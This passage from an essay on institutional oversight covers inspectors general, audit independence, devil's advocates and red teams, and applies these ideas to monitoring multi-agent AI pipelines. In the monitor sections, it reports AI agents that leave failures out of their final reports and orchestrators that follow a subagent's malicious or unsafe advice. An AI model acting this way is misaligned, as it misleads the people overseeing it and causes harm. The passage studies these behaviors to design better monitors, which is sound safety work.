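The US Inspector General Act of 1978 deals with this by dividing the powers among people with different interests. In the large departments, the president nominates an inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice, which by law should rest on integrity and professional ability, not party. The department's head generally supervises the inspector general but normally cannot stop an audit or investigation. The secretary of defense, however, may halt inquiries that touch on matters such as operational plans or intelligence, with notice to Congress. Inspectors general have a right to see the department's records. Their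 regular reports go to the department's head and then to Congress, which votes on the budget, so the head can't withhold findings from it.

Inspectors general may have little to fear from the officers they investigate, but they are vulnerable to dismissal by the president. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since an amendment in 2022, detailed reasons for each case. On January 24, 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, without that notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight, because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the Act guarantees an inspector general only a month's delay and a written explanation.

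### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The effect of inspector general laws is hard to measure because they aren't adopted at random. But the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomized test of auditors' independence with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by their research network, J-PAL, describes the design and results.

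Since 1996, every plant in Gujarat with high pollution potential has had to hire a private auditor, who measures its air and water pollution three times a year and sends the regulator an annual report. The regulator can cut off a plant's water and electricity, and in the year before the study it did so to almost 10% of plants, at least temporarily. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and by 2009 the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

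The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to a new system.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | A random draw decided |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Check on the auditor | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, without warning |
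| Bonus for accuracy | None | Yes, in the second year |

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants in the existing system to learn how accurate the auditors were. The college staff arrived soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants with the same technology. Most studies of reporting can't check accuracy this way because nobody goes back to verify what was reported.

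Under the existing system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Misreporting was much worse for particulate matter, where auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors passed on less than an eighth of the violations, so a larger share was lost in this one step than in all five layers of the chain described earlier. They also reported nearly three-quarters of plants as polluting just under the limit, when only 19% were. An auditor who wants to please a plant only needs to report a figure just within the limit.

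Low fees explain part of this. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who did all the tests for the average fee would have lost 16,000. J-PAL concludes that many auditors probably skipped some tests.

In the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a violation as compliance, a fall of 80%. Their readings still bunched slightly below the limit. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the job and not from more honest auditors.

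The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings spread. Most of the drop was in water pollution, the regulator's priority, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a later case study, puts the reduction at 28%. It also reports that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so that neither the plant nor the regulator's staff can choose them.

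The reforms were introduced together, so it is unclear whether random assignment would have worked without the back-checks, or whether either would have worked without a fee that covered the cost of the tests. The case study gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since the scheme went statewide. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on the audit reports. In an army where inspections lead to neither punishment nor repairs, better inspectors would still produce more accurate figures, but the condition of the trucks would probably not improve.

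### When the inspector and the inspected can make a deal

The existing Gujarat system could produce false reports without any secret agreement, but inspectors may also collude with the people they inspect. Jean Tirole, a French economist, modeled this in 1986 with a principal who wants information, a supervisor who may find it and an agent who wants it hidden. The supervisor can conceal evidence but can't invent it. If the agent loses more from the evidence than the supervisor gains by handing it over, both can benefit from a deal to conceal it. To prevent such a deal, the principal has to make disclosure worth at least as much to the supervisor as concealment is worth to the agent.

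Suppose a workshop chief will lose a $10,000 bonus if an inspector reports the dead trucks. The chief would pay up to $10,000 to stop the report, so the general would have to offer the inspector at least that much to make it. If the general instead sends a second, honest inspector to a random 20% of workshops and fines any inspector who kept quiet, a bribe gives the chief only an 80% chance of escape, so the chief will pay at most $8,000. The inspector has a 20% chance of being fined, so a $40,000 fine, which costs the inspector $8,000 on average, is enough to prevent the bribe without any reward for reporting. If the general repeats half the inspections, a $10,000 fine is enough.

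Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modeled a version of this arrangement in 1993. A firm's owners have an internal auditor who may collude with the manager, and an honest but costly external auditor whom they can send in some of the time. The external auditor is useful partly because the risk of an external audit deters the internal auditor from hiding things. The repeat readings in Gujarat had the same deterrent effect.

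In an army, a chief is more likely to bribe an inspector with a favor than with cash, and a favor is worth less to the inspector than it costs the chief. If putting in a kind word with the promotion board costs the chief $10,000 worth of trouble but is worth only $5,000 to the inspector, the general can outbid the chief with a reward just over $5,000. Random assignment lowers the favor's value further, because an inspector who won't see the same workshop again can't count on the chief to return the favor next year.

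Rewards can also backfire. An inspector paid for each fault has a reason to report faults that don't exist, or to threaten to. Gujarat's second-year bonus avoided this by rewarding accurate readings, whether or not they showed a fault.

### The inquiry at Central Command

A second inspector can remeasure a smokestack's emissions, but judgments are harder to inspect. The Defense Department's inspector general found this in an inquiry into US Central Command's intelligence about the war against Islamic State. Central Command is the headquarters responsible for the Middle East.

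The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) traces the case to a letter of May 28, 2015, from a member of Central Command's intelligence directorate. The writer accused its leaders of imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces, with American help, fought well and Islamic State struggled. They allegedly did this through daily changes, many of them small, and reorganized the staff to add a layer of managers who would enforce the narrative. A second complainant alleged that the top two officials routinely rewrote and suppressed reports. Other witnesses said bad news needed stronger proof, or more sources, than good news.

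Fine (2017), then acting inspector general, described the inquiry to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*. More than 30 of his staff interviewed 120 witnesses and collected over 17 million documents and files, about 2 million of them emails. They used search terms to narrow the collection to some 425,000 and reviewed every one. They looked into more than 25 specific allegations, and asked intelligence officials elsewhere in Washington how Central Command's reports compared with their own.

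They did not find that anyone had falsified intelligence, or that the leaders had distorted it systematically or on purpose. Nor did they substantiate the charges of suppression and improper delay. Some of the outside officials thought Central Command's reports were somewhat more optimistic than their own agencies', but none of the officials called them inaccurate or unreasonable. Yet almost half of the analysts in the command's joint intelligence center who gave an opinion believed that someone was skewing the intelligence. Fine called this perception a significant problem in itself, and blamed much of it on leaders who changed things without explaining why. For example, the inquiry found it reasonable that leaders had turned a daily summary into a shorter product for executives, but analysts suspected that the purpose was to enforce the narrative. People whose paragraphs are cut can't easily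 tell whether leaders wanted a shorter report or had an incentive to remove the content.

The inquiry also tried to measure distortion directly. Its staff randomly sampled 140 finished reports, found 3,442 drafts, and compared each report's first draft with its final version where both survived. If the complainants were right, the edits should have made Islamic State look weaker and the Iraqi forces stronger.

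| Change between first draft and final version | In the alleged direction | In the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Single edits about Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Single edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |
| Overall tone of a report on Islamic State | 5 | 9 |
| Overall tone of a report on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 |

The only statistically significant difference over the whole period was in overall tone on Islamic State, and it was in the opposite direction from the one alleged. The edits split 30 to 15, but when the inspectors compared the average numbers of changes across reports, they found no significant difference at 90% confidence. A split that uneven would turn up only about 4% of the time if each edit were an independent coin toss, but these edits were not independent, because they came from a few dozen reports and several could share an editor. With a sample this small, the comparison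 could still have missed a moderate slant, and Fine's office acknowledged that the lopsided count may have contributed to the analysts' suspicions.

The method also had limits. The staff did not count wholly new paragraphs or slides, because they couldn't tell whether these reflected new intelligence or a change of mind. A first draft is also a poor baseline if analysts have learned what their editors will accept, since they will leave out unwelcome sentences before an editor sees the draft. Because the records were thin, the staff could identify who had changed the tone, or at what level, in only nine of the 32 reports with such edits. They found the reason for an edit in just one.

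A Joint Task Force of House members also investigated, and concluded in its interim report that management changes from mid-2014 had led to intelligence products "inconsistent with the judgments of many senior, career analysts". This is compatible with Fine's findings, because the task force asked whether the product differed from what the analysts thought, while Fine's office mainly asked whether anyone had distorted it on purpose, which is much harder to prove. The task force's question matters more to a general planning a move, who needs an accurate assessment regardless of anyone's intentions.

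The directorate's task created a conflict of interest that no rule about inspectors could remove. Intelligence staff usually report on the enemy, but these analysts also had to assess the Iraqi forces their own command was training, so they were in effect evaluating their commander's work. Fine noted that this caused friction with the officers who ran operations.

The inquiry was also slow. The letter reached an inspector general about a year after Mosul fell to Islamic State, the full investigation opened that September, and the public version of the report came out on February 1, 2017. An inspection on that scale can correct an organization, but it takes too long to fix the next day's briefing.

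### What a monitor agent reads, and who hears from it

A monitor agent can do in minutes what took Fine's staff more than a year, because the trace already exists and nobody has to reconstruct it from emails. Its independence depends on the same things as an inspector's, though the details differ.

A monitor agent can find only the problems that show up in its inputs. In the truck example, a monitor that reads only the sentence "131 of 150 trucks are ready" has no sign of a problem. If it also reads the subagents' reports, it may notice the phrase "most recent readable records". Only a monitor with access to the third subagent's trace can see the error message and the switch to last year's file. Guo and colleagues found that agents that misreported a failure usually recorded it accurately in their logs, so access to the trace probably matters more than the monitor's ability.

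When a monitor raises an alarm, it should quote the line of the trace that triggered it, so that the officer can judge the alarm without relying on the monitor's interpretation. A monitor is also an agent and may fail without reporting it, so its form needs an option for traces it could not read, and the surrounding system should count the traces it opened.

Someone must have time to review a monitor's alarms. Suppose a pipeline completes 10,000 runs, 100 of which have a failure that the final report omits. A monitor that catches 70% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the sound runs raises 268 alarms, of which 198 are false. A person who finds nothing wrong in about three out of four alarms may soon stop reading them. Sending the alarms to the orchestrator instead would avoid this fatigue, but the orchestrator would then be judging alarms about its own summary.

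*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) gives good reason to avoid that. The researchers built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator works through four subagents. One pursues a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction, and the other three serve the user. They tested eight models as orchestrators under three harnesses, the software that starts agents and carries messages between them. Another model scored the results, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96 runs.

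Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% of tasks without an independent check and 34.9% of tasks with one. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking, because orchestrators usually decided for themselves whether to order a check, and a cautious orchestrator may both check more and trust advice less. A further test required one model, Minimax-M3, to have the work checked before it changed anything. The model then overlooked risks much less often under two of the three harnesses, but more often under the third, which seldom passed safer responses back to the orchestrator. The score for actual harm at the end barely changed under any harness, and under one of them the time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds.

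Orchestrators often ignore warnings. When one subagent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the systems. In tasks where one subagent recommended something dangerous, another had offered a safer response 84.0% of the time, but the safer response decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The subagents that raised these warnings were inside the team and had no way to reach a person. A monitor that reports to a person at least gets its warning past the orchestrator, which is the agent most likely to ignore it.

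Timing also made a large difference. In tasks where all four subagents had answered and contrary evidence had arrived, Mao and colleagues found that risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came after. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. For steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting files, a monitor should be able to hold the action until a person has looked, because a weekly list of errors would come too late.

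The monitor should be separate from the orchestrator, which should not start it, write its instructions, choose which traces it reads or switch it off. A monitor agent has no use for the chief's $10,000, so the deals in Tirole's model are less of a worry than the incentives of the people around it. If the team that must launch the pipeline by June also sets the monitor's alarm threshold, and every alarm delays the launch by a day, the team will tend to raise the threshold. The Gujarat remedy applies here quite directly. A different team should own the monitor, and someone should recheck a random share of the runs it passed.

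### Two monitors that miss the same things

If one monitor misses 30% of hidden failures, adding a second looks like a cheap improvement. Two monitors that each miss 30%, independently of each other, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses are correlated, the share that escapes both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is each monitor's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent monitors to 1 for monitors that always miss the same failures. With *m* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.6, the sum is 0.09 + 0.126, or about 22%.

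Out of 1,000 failures, the first monitor catches 700. A second monitor with the same 30% miss rate catches another 210 if its misses are independent of the first's, but only 84 if the correlation is 0.6. A much worse monitor can still be the better second monitor if its misses are independent. If it misses 60% of failures on its own, the two together miss 18%, compared with 21.6% for the correlated pair.

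Two monitors' individual miss rates don't show how correlated their misses are. A builder has to run both monitors on the same known failures and count how many both miss. Some correlation will remain whichever models are used, since no monitor can find a failure that left no trace in the material it reads.

The most obvious concern is about copies of one model. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would differ, and concludes that if one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. When it started 30 agents on the same model at once to build a game, 18 gave a branch of the code the same name. In another test, it asked agents to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. Anthropic expects agents in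 ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and instructions.

Anthropic searched the same software for security flaws in two ways. One used separate agents, each assigned a fixed section of code, and the other used a team of 45 agents that could talk to each other and choose where to look. The team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the team missed nine that the separate agents caught, even though its search was far larger and used the same model. Copies of a model can evidently be more useful when they have different instructions and places to look than when they do the same job.

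Different models are not independent either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Unlike the 0.6 in the calculation above, this figure measures how often two models agree once both have failed, not how often they fail together. If the questions had four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time, so 60% is well above chance. Errors were most alike among the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A careful builder would otherwise choose those models as monitors.

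Even so, a different model can be a much more useful critic. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a subagent of the same model family, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. These results favor a monitor from a different family, but they can't be used to estimate *ρ* because they measure how well corrections worked, not how often the models missed the same fault.

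Gradient Institute recommends mixing methods as well as models, with human review and fixed rules alongside AI judges. In the truck example, a few lines of ordinary code could search each trace for a failed file read and raise an alarm if the final report doesn't mention it. This rule would miss most other failures, but its result would not depend on wording such as "most recent readable records", which might falsely reassure two language models in the same way.

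OpenAI combines several methods to monitor the agents it uses internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal state, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Because a probe reads numbers inside the model and a reviewer presumably reads text, their errors may overlap less than those of two reviewers would.

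Coverage limits what a monitor can catch, so one that detects 70% of failures but covers only half the runs catches 35% of the total. OpenAI describes its system as monitoring internal traffic, and treats outside use of its Astra model separately. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which builds the agents, runs the monitors and employs the people who respond. Its position is roughly that of a Gujarat plant before 2009, which chose its own auditor. OpenAI does list audits and red-teaming among its checks on the monitors.

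## Devil's advocates

Inspectors and monitors look for facts that a report left out. A devil's advocate attacks shared beliefs, such as the belief that a plan will work, that sometimes lead people at the top to explain away the facts they do receive. For example, a general who is sure the fleet is ready may take a report of fifty broken-down trucks for a clerical error.

The name comes from the Catholic Church. From 1587, one official argued for making a candidate a saint, and another, the devil's advocate, argued against it, for example by calling the candidate's miracles frauds. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), by the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, points out that this was only one check in a process that could take decades. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer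 who had publicly called her a fraud, to make the case against her, then heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

### How the procedure works

The leader appoints the advocate before the group has settled on an answer, and normally picks someone who did not write the plan. The advocate reads the plan and the evidence behind it, and lists what has to be true for it to work. If the plan is to move a brigade 300 kilometers on Friday with 131 trucks reported "ready", the list would include that the count is recent and that "ready" means able to drive that far. After the planners present, but before the leader states a preference, the advocate challenges these assumptions one by one. The planners must answer each objection or change the plan, and then the leader decides.

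The group's duty to answer the advocate matters most and is the easiest to skip. Without it, the group can thank the advocate and carry on as before.

A devil's advocate only criticizes a plan. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, someone also argues for a complete rival plan built on contrary assumptions. For the brigade, the rival planners might assume that only 95 trucks will start and plan to send half the load by rail. The leader can then compare the two plans, and the debate shows where their assumptions differ.

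Neither technique is clearly better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task and had each use one of the two. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The study also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinctions they draw when thinking about a problem. Low-complexity groups with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations than the other groups and shared the work less equally. These findings come from a small sample, with only about six groups for each combination of technique and complexity level.

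### The same argument from a real and an assigned opponent

Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent could replace real dissent and tested this in two experiments published in 2001. In one, which she ran with Connell, Rogers and Brown, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from bands that started at $1 to $75,000 and ended at more than $525,000. Everyone privately favored less than $150,000.

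The messages each participant read were in fact scripted. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. The remaining member, person B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When person B disagreed, participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real opponent listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of what others had written, and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position. The exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves they had been right.

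Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether matching the role to the person better would fix this. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. The accomplice played either a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. At the end, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could.

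Only the real dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, even when everybody knew that the advocate believed the position being argued. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage in earnest with a role-player because they can't persuade one to change position, and that a role-player doesn't show the courage of someone who opposes the group unasked.

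An assigned objection also carries less information than a real one. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and a real skeptic objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. When the skeptic objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 20% to 60%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so an objection leaves the chance at 20%, and the general can learn only from the argument itself. This explains why a sensible listener would discount most assigned advocates, but not the case where the group knew that the advocate believed the argument, because that objection was as informative as the real dissenter's.

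The scripts were needed to keep the arguments identical, but they removed much of what happens in a meeting. Person B could not respond to a good counterargument, and nobody had to keep working with B the next day. Outside the laboratory, assigned advocates may also argue less well. Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that advocates often fail to press their attack on the dominant view because they have little to gain from doing so zealously.

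Two German experiments used people with real differences of opinion. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, asked each which option they favored, and formed groups of three. In some groups all three agreed, and in others one disagreed. Half the groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers then checked whether each group mainly sought information that supported its favorite option.

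A real minority did more to prevent that bias than a devil's advocate. Confidence accounted for an important part of the effect, presumably because a group that agrees from the start feels too sure to look further. This result matters for filtered reporting because a staff that requests only supporting evidence will have little bad news to pass up.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey used the same two-by-two design in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) to study why groups keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate showed less tendency to escalate. A devil's advocate may therefore be most useful where somebody already disagrees, perhaps because the role guarantees the minority's view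 a hearing.

### Why other studies found a benefit

Earlier research was more favorable to devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the laboratory studies in 1990 and concluded that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than groups told to reach consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again. In the course notes *Improving deliberation*, Collins calls the research on devil's advocates mixed.

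Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are mostly compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. Schwenk examined the first comparison, and Nemeth's experiments mainly tested the second.

The findings still conflict, because devil's advocates did not improve the solutions at all in Nemeth's management experiment. The difference in tasks may explain this. In the planning studies, judges scored how well a group had examined the assumptions behind a plan, which are what an advocate attacks, whereas Nemeth counted new solutions to an open problem. An advocate can be useful without making anyone think more creatively, for example by getting planners to check the date on a truck count.

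A leader also can't order someone to disagree sincerely. If the whole staff believes a plan is sound, the only critic available is an assigned one. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested a stronger version of the exercise to Schlitz. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. She offers it as an example and has no experiment testing it, but several days of research will turn up facts that ten minutes of role-play would miss.

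### Israel's contrary-view unit

Israel has the best-known permanent devil's advocate. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli military intelligence still believed they would not go to war. The Agranat Commission of inquiry (1974) found that ambiguous reports had begun to shake the intelligence branch's confidence by the day before the attack, but its summary that day still rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low". According to INSS, an Israeli research institute, the defense minister's main forum for such questions excluded anyone with a different assessment, including the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service.

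After the war, military intelligence set up a small unit to argue the contrary view. It is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit combines the devil's advocate's role with a skip-level channel. It can challenge any assessment and send its papers to the most senior people in the army and the government, but it can't make anyone act on them.

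By the time Hamas attacked from Gaza on October 7, 2023, the unit's staff had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, written for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, considered this too few people to test assessments of all the threats Israel faces. Before the attack, the prevailing belief was that Hamas wanted quiet for the sake of Gaza's economy and could not mount a large ground attack.

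The head of the unit did challenge this belief. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives his later account. He said he had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He made this case in written notes sent on September 21 and 26 to decision-makers throughout the army and the political leadership, at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment on September 26, and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

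Nothing changed, and the first known request from a senior leader for a skeptical look at the intelligence on Gaza came in the early hours of October 7, when the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered a review. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the warning signs around that time included dozens of newly activated SIM cards, movements by rocket and anti-tank units, and the Hamas military chief's move into an emergency shelter.

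Real dissenters did no better than the head of the unit, which makes Nemeth's laboratory result a doubtful explanation for his failure to persuade. He apparently believed what he wrote, but his readers could treat the notes as routine because his job was to disagree. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior officers by email that Hamas had rehearsed a large attack plan and could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel answered that it sounded imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border reported suspicious activity at the fence, and a senior commander threatened one of them with a court-martial if she went on talking "nonsense".

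Hanauer and Connell doubt that a better-staffed unit would have changed anyone's mind. They may be right, but more staff could have helped to close a gap in the unit's case. That case reportedly rested on regional politics and gave reasons why Hamas might want a fight, while the sergeant had evidence of the drills. A paper that combined the two would have been harder to dismiss than either alone. A rule requiring the head of military intelligence to answer in writing, and to list the evidence that would change the assessment, would at least have brought the drills into the discussion.

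### Agents told to disagree

A builder can add a devil's advocate to an agent pipeline with one line of instructions. But a language model has no stake in any view, so it is unclear whether the difference between real and assigned dissent applies to it.

Models have views in the limited sense that they answer some contested questions consistently. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models. They asked each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 on which every model held to its answer. The models then debated one another before a weaker model as judge, and won more often when they defended their original position. Yet when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated those against their own positions higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. An advocate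 assigned a view it does not hold may therefore write arguments that are rated higher but persuade less.

When Carro and colleagues described the judge's personality to the models, they also tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. This is a reason not to tell an objecting agent what the officer hopes to hear.

Critics stay in role more easily than defenders. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes a system in which models analyze political statements, one charitably and one critically. A single contradicting fact could make a model abandon the charitable role, but models kept better to the critical role, which is the one a devil's advocate plays.

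In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested how agents respond to a devil's advocate. Pairs of agents built on different companies' models first debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Qian then went back to selected turns and told one agent to oppose the message it was answering, without telling the other agent. The table compares the other agent's responses with those in the original debates, with 300 cases in each column.

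| The other agent's response | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with the message | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leaned toward disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its chosen option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Changed its conclusion, according to a judge model | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Forced opposition made the debate look much livelier, but the difference in chosen options was only about four cases in 300. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, endorsed the reasoning in its earlier statement somewhat less after forced opposition (5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after the original reply (6.26), but it mostly kept its answer.

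The listening agent did not know that its critic had been assigned to disagree, so it had no reason to discount the criticism as role-play. In Nemeth's experiments, people ignored the assigned critic and responded to the sincere one. Qian's agents held their positions against a critic who looked sincere, so more authentic dissent would probably not have helped here.

Qian's explanation is that agents with the same prompt and general knowledge seldom have new information for each other. They did change their answers when an argument included something they had missed, such as how people ordinarily read a survey question. Qian therefore recommends giving the members of a debate different information, environments or tools, but leaves testing this to future work. The questions had no right answers, so keeping an answer was not a mistake, and the experiment does not show how agents would respond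 to an objection that exposed an error.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) offers some evidence on devil's advocates by measuring how often a model gives in to other agents that confidently state a wrong answer. When the answers of three wrong agents reached the model as tool output, it gave in 97.8% of the time. When one of the three instead argued for the right answer, the rate fell to 44.3%. The rate was 55.3% when the dissenter stated the right answer without reasons, and 67.5% when it gave poor reasons.

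Part of the drop could come from having two wrong agents instead of three. Still, it resembles Nemeth's claim that a majority of people draws its power from being unanimous and that a single challenger breaks that power. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points the same way. But the dissenter in these tests was always right. A devil's advocate objects to right answers too, and a model that moves this far on a bare assertion might move just as easily toward a wrong answer.

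In the truck example, an agent told to attack the sentence "131 of 150 trucks are ready" will write that the figures may be out of date. This happens to be true, but the agent would write the same about a perfect count, so the officer learns nothing from it. If the agent had the subagents' traces, it could quote the error message and name last year's file. The builder can test whether an advocate is useful by running it on reports with and without known faults, then checking whether a reader who isn't told which is which can tell them apart from the objections.

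Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators often ignore warnings, so the person should receive each of the advocate's objections together with the orchestrator's answer. If the orchestrator has no answer, it should have to leave the objection open.

### A language model as the critic in a human team

A person who plays devil's advocate for long may end up disliked. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, argue that software can take over the role by raising disagreement as a routine step, so that no team member has to risk their standing. This would matter most in a hierarchy, where a captain takes a risk by questioning a colonel's plan.

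*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) offers some support for this. It describes groups of junior and senior members in which a language model argued against the prevailing view. One junior member said afterward, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Juniors' sense of safety rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Another participant tended to ignore the model more as the discussion went on, as Nemeth's results would predict for a critic that everyone knows is playing a part.

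It is harder to show that devil's advocates improve decisions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites earlier work by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under certain conditions. In the paper's own experiment, 45 design students each drafted a redesign of a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes, and then revised it. Some reflected on their draft, some followed written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an agent that voiced those people's objections.

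Both the written steps and the agent led students to reconsider more and improve their proposals more than plain reflection did. The agent raised more conflicting viewpoints than the written steps, and its users came up with more ideas and discarded more. But a page of instructions provided much of the benefit, and it is cheaper and easier to inspect than an agent. The students also worked alone, so the experiment can't show what happens when a group has already agreed.

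Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested groups on a task in which members held different information about several candidates. They randomly assigned each group no help, a language model that messaged members privately, or one that messaged the whole group. The model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. Members shared significantly more information about the correct candidate when the model addressed the whole group, and spent less time repeating what everyone already knew when it messaged them privately. Participants also found the model that addressed the whole group easier to work with.

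The model did all three jobs, so the gain could have come mostly from prompting the quiet members, who may have held the missing facts. In a staff meeting about the trucks, asking the silent maintenance officer what she has seen this week could well help more than any argument the model can invent.

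## Red teams and planted tests

A devil's advocate who doubts that 131 trucks are ready can only argue the point. A red team could pick 20 of them without warning, order their crews to drive 50 kilometers that night, and count how many arrive. If only 14 do, the planners have to explain the other six, whether or not anyone on the red team thought the plan was bad. The general also learns more from this result than from an assigned objection, because a sound fleet would usually pass the test, while a devil's advocate would object either way.

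A passed test proves less than a failed one. If all 20 trucks arrive, the general knows that those trucks can drive 50 kilometers on one dry night, but has learned little about whether they could drive 300 kilometers with a full load.

### From mandate to required response

Armies use the term "red team" in more than one way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as a team that subjects an organization's plans, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. Such a team can amount to a well-organized devil's advocate. The handbook calls a team that plays the enemy a red cell. In the US military, a cyber red team attacks its own side's systems. The official definition, as quoted by ExecutiveGov, is a group authorized "to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities".

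The authorization comes first, because without it nobody could tell the team from an intruder. The Department of Defense's January 2024 instruction, *DoDI 8585.01*, sets the scope and authority of cyber red teams and assigns responsibility for judging the risks of the test itself. It also covers deconfliction, which keeps a test from interfering with other operations. For the night drive, a mandate would state which trucks the team may call out, on which nights, and who can stop the drive after an accident.

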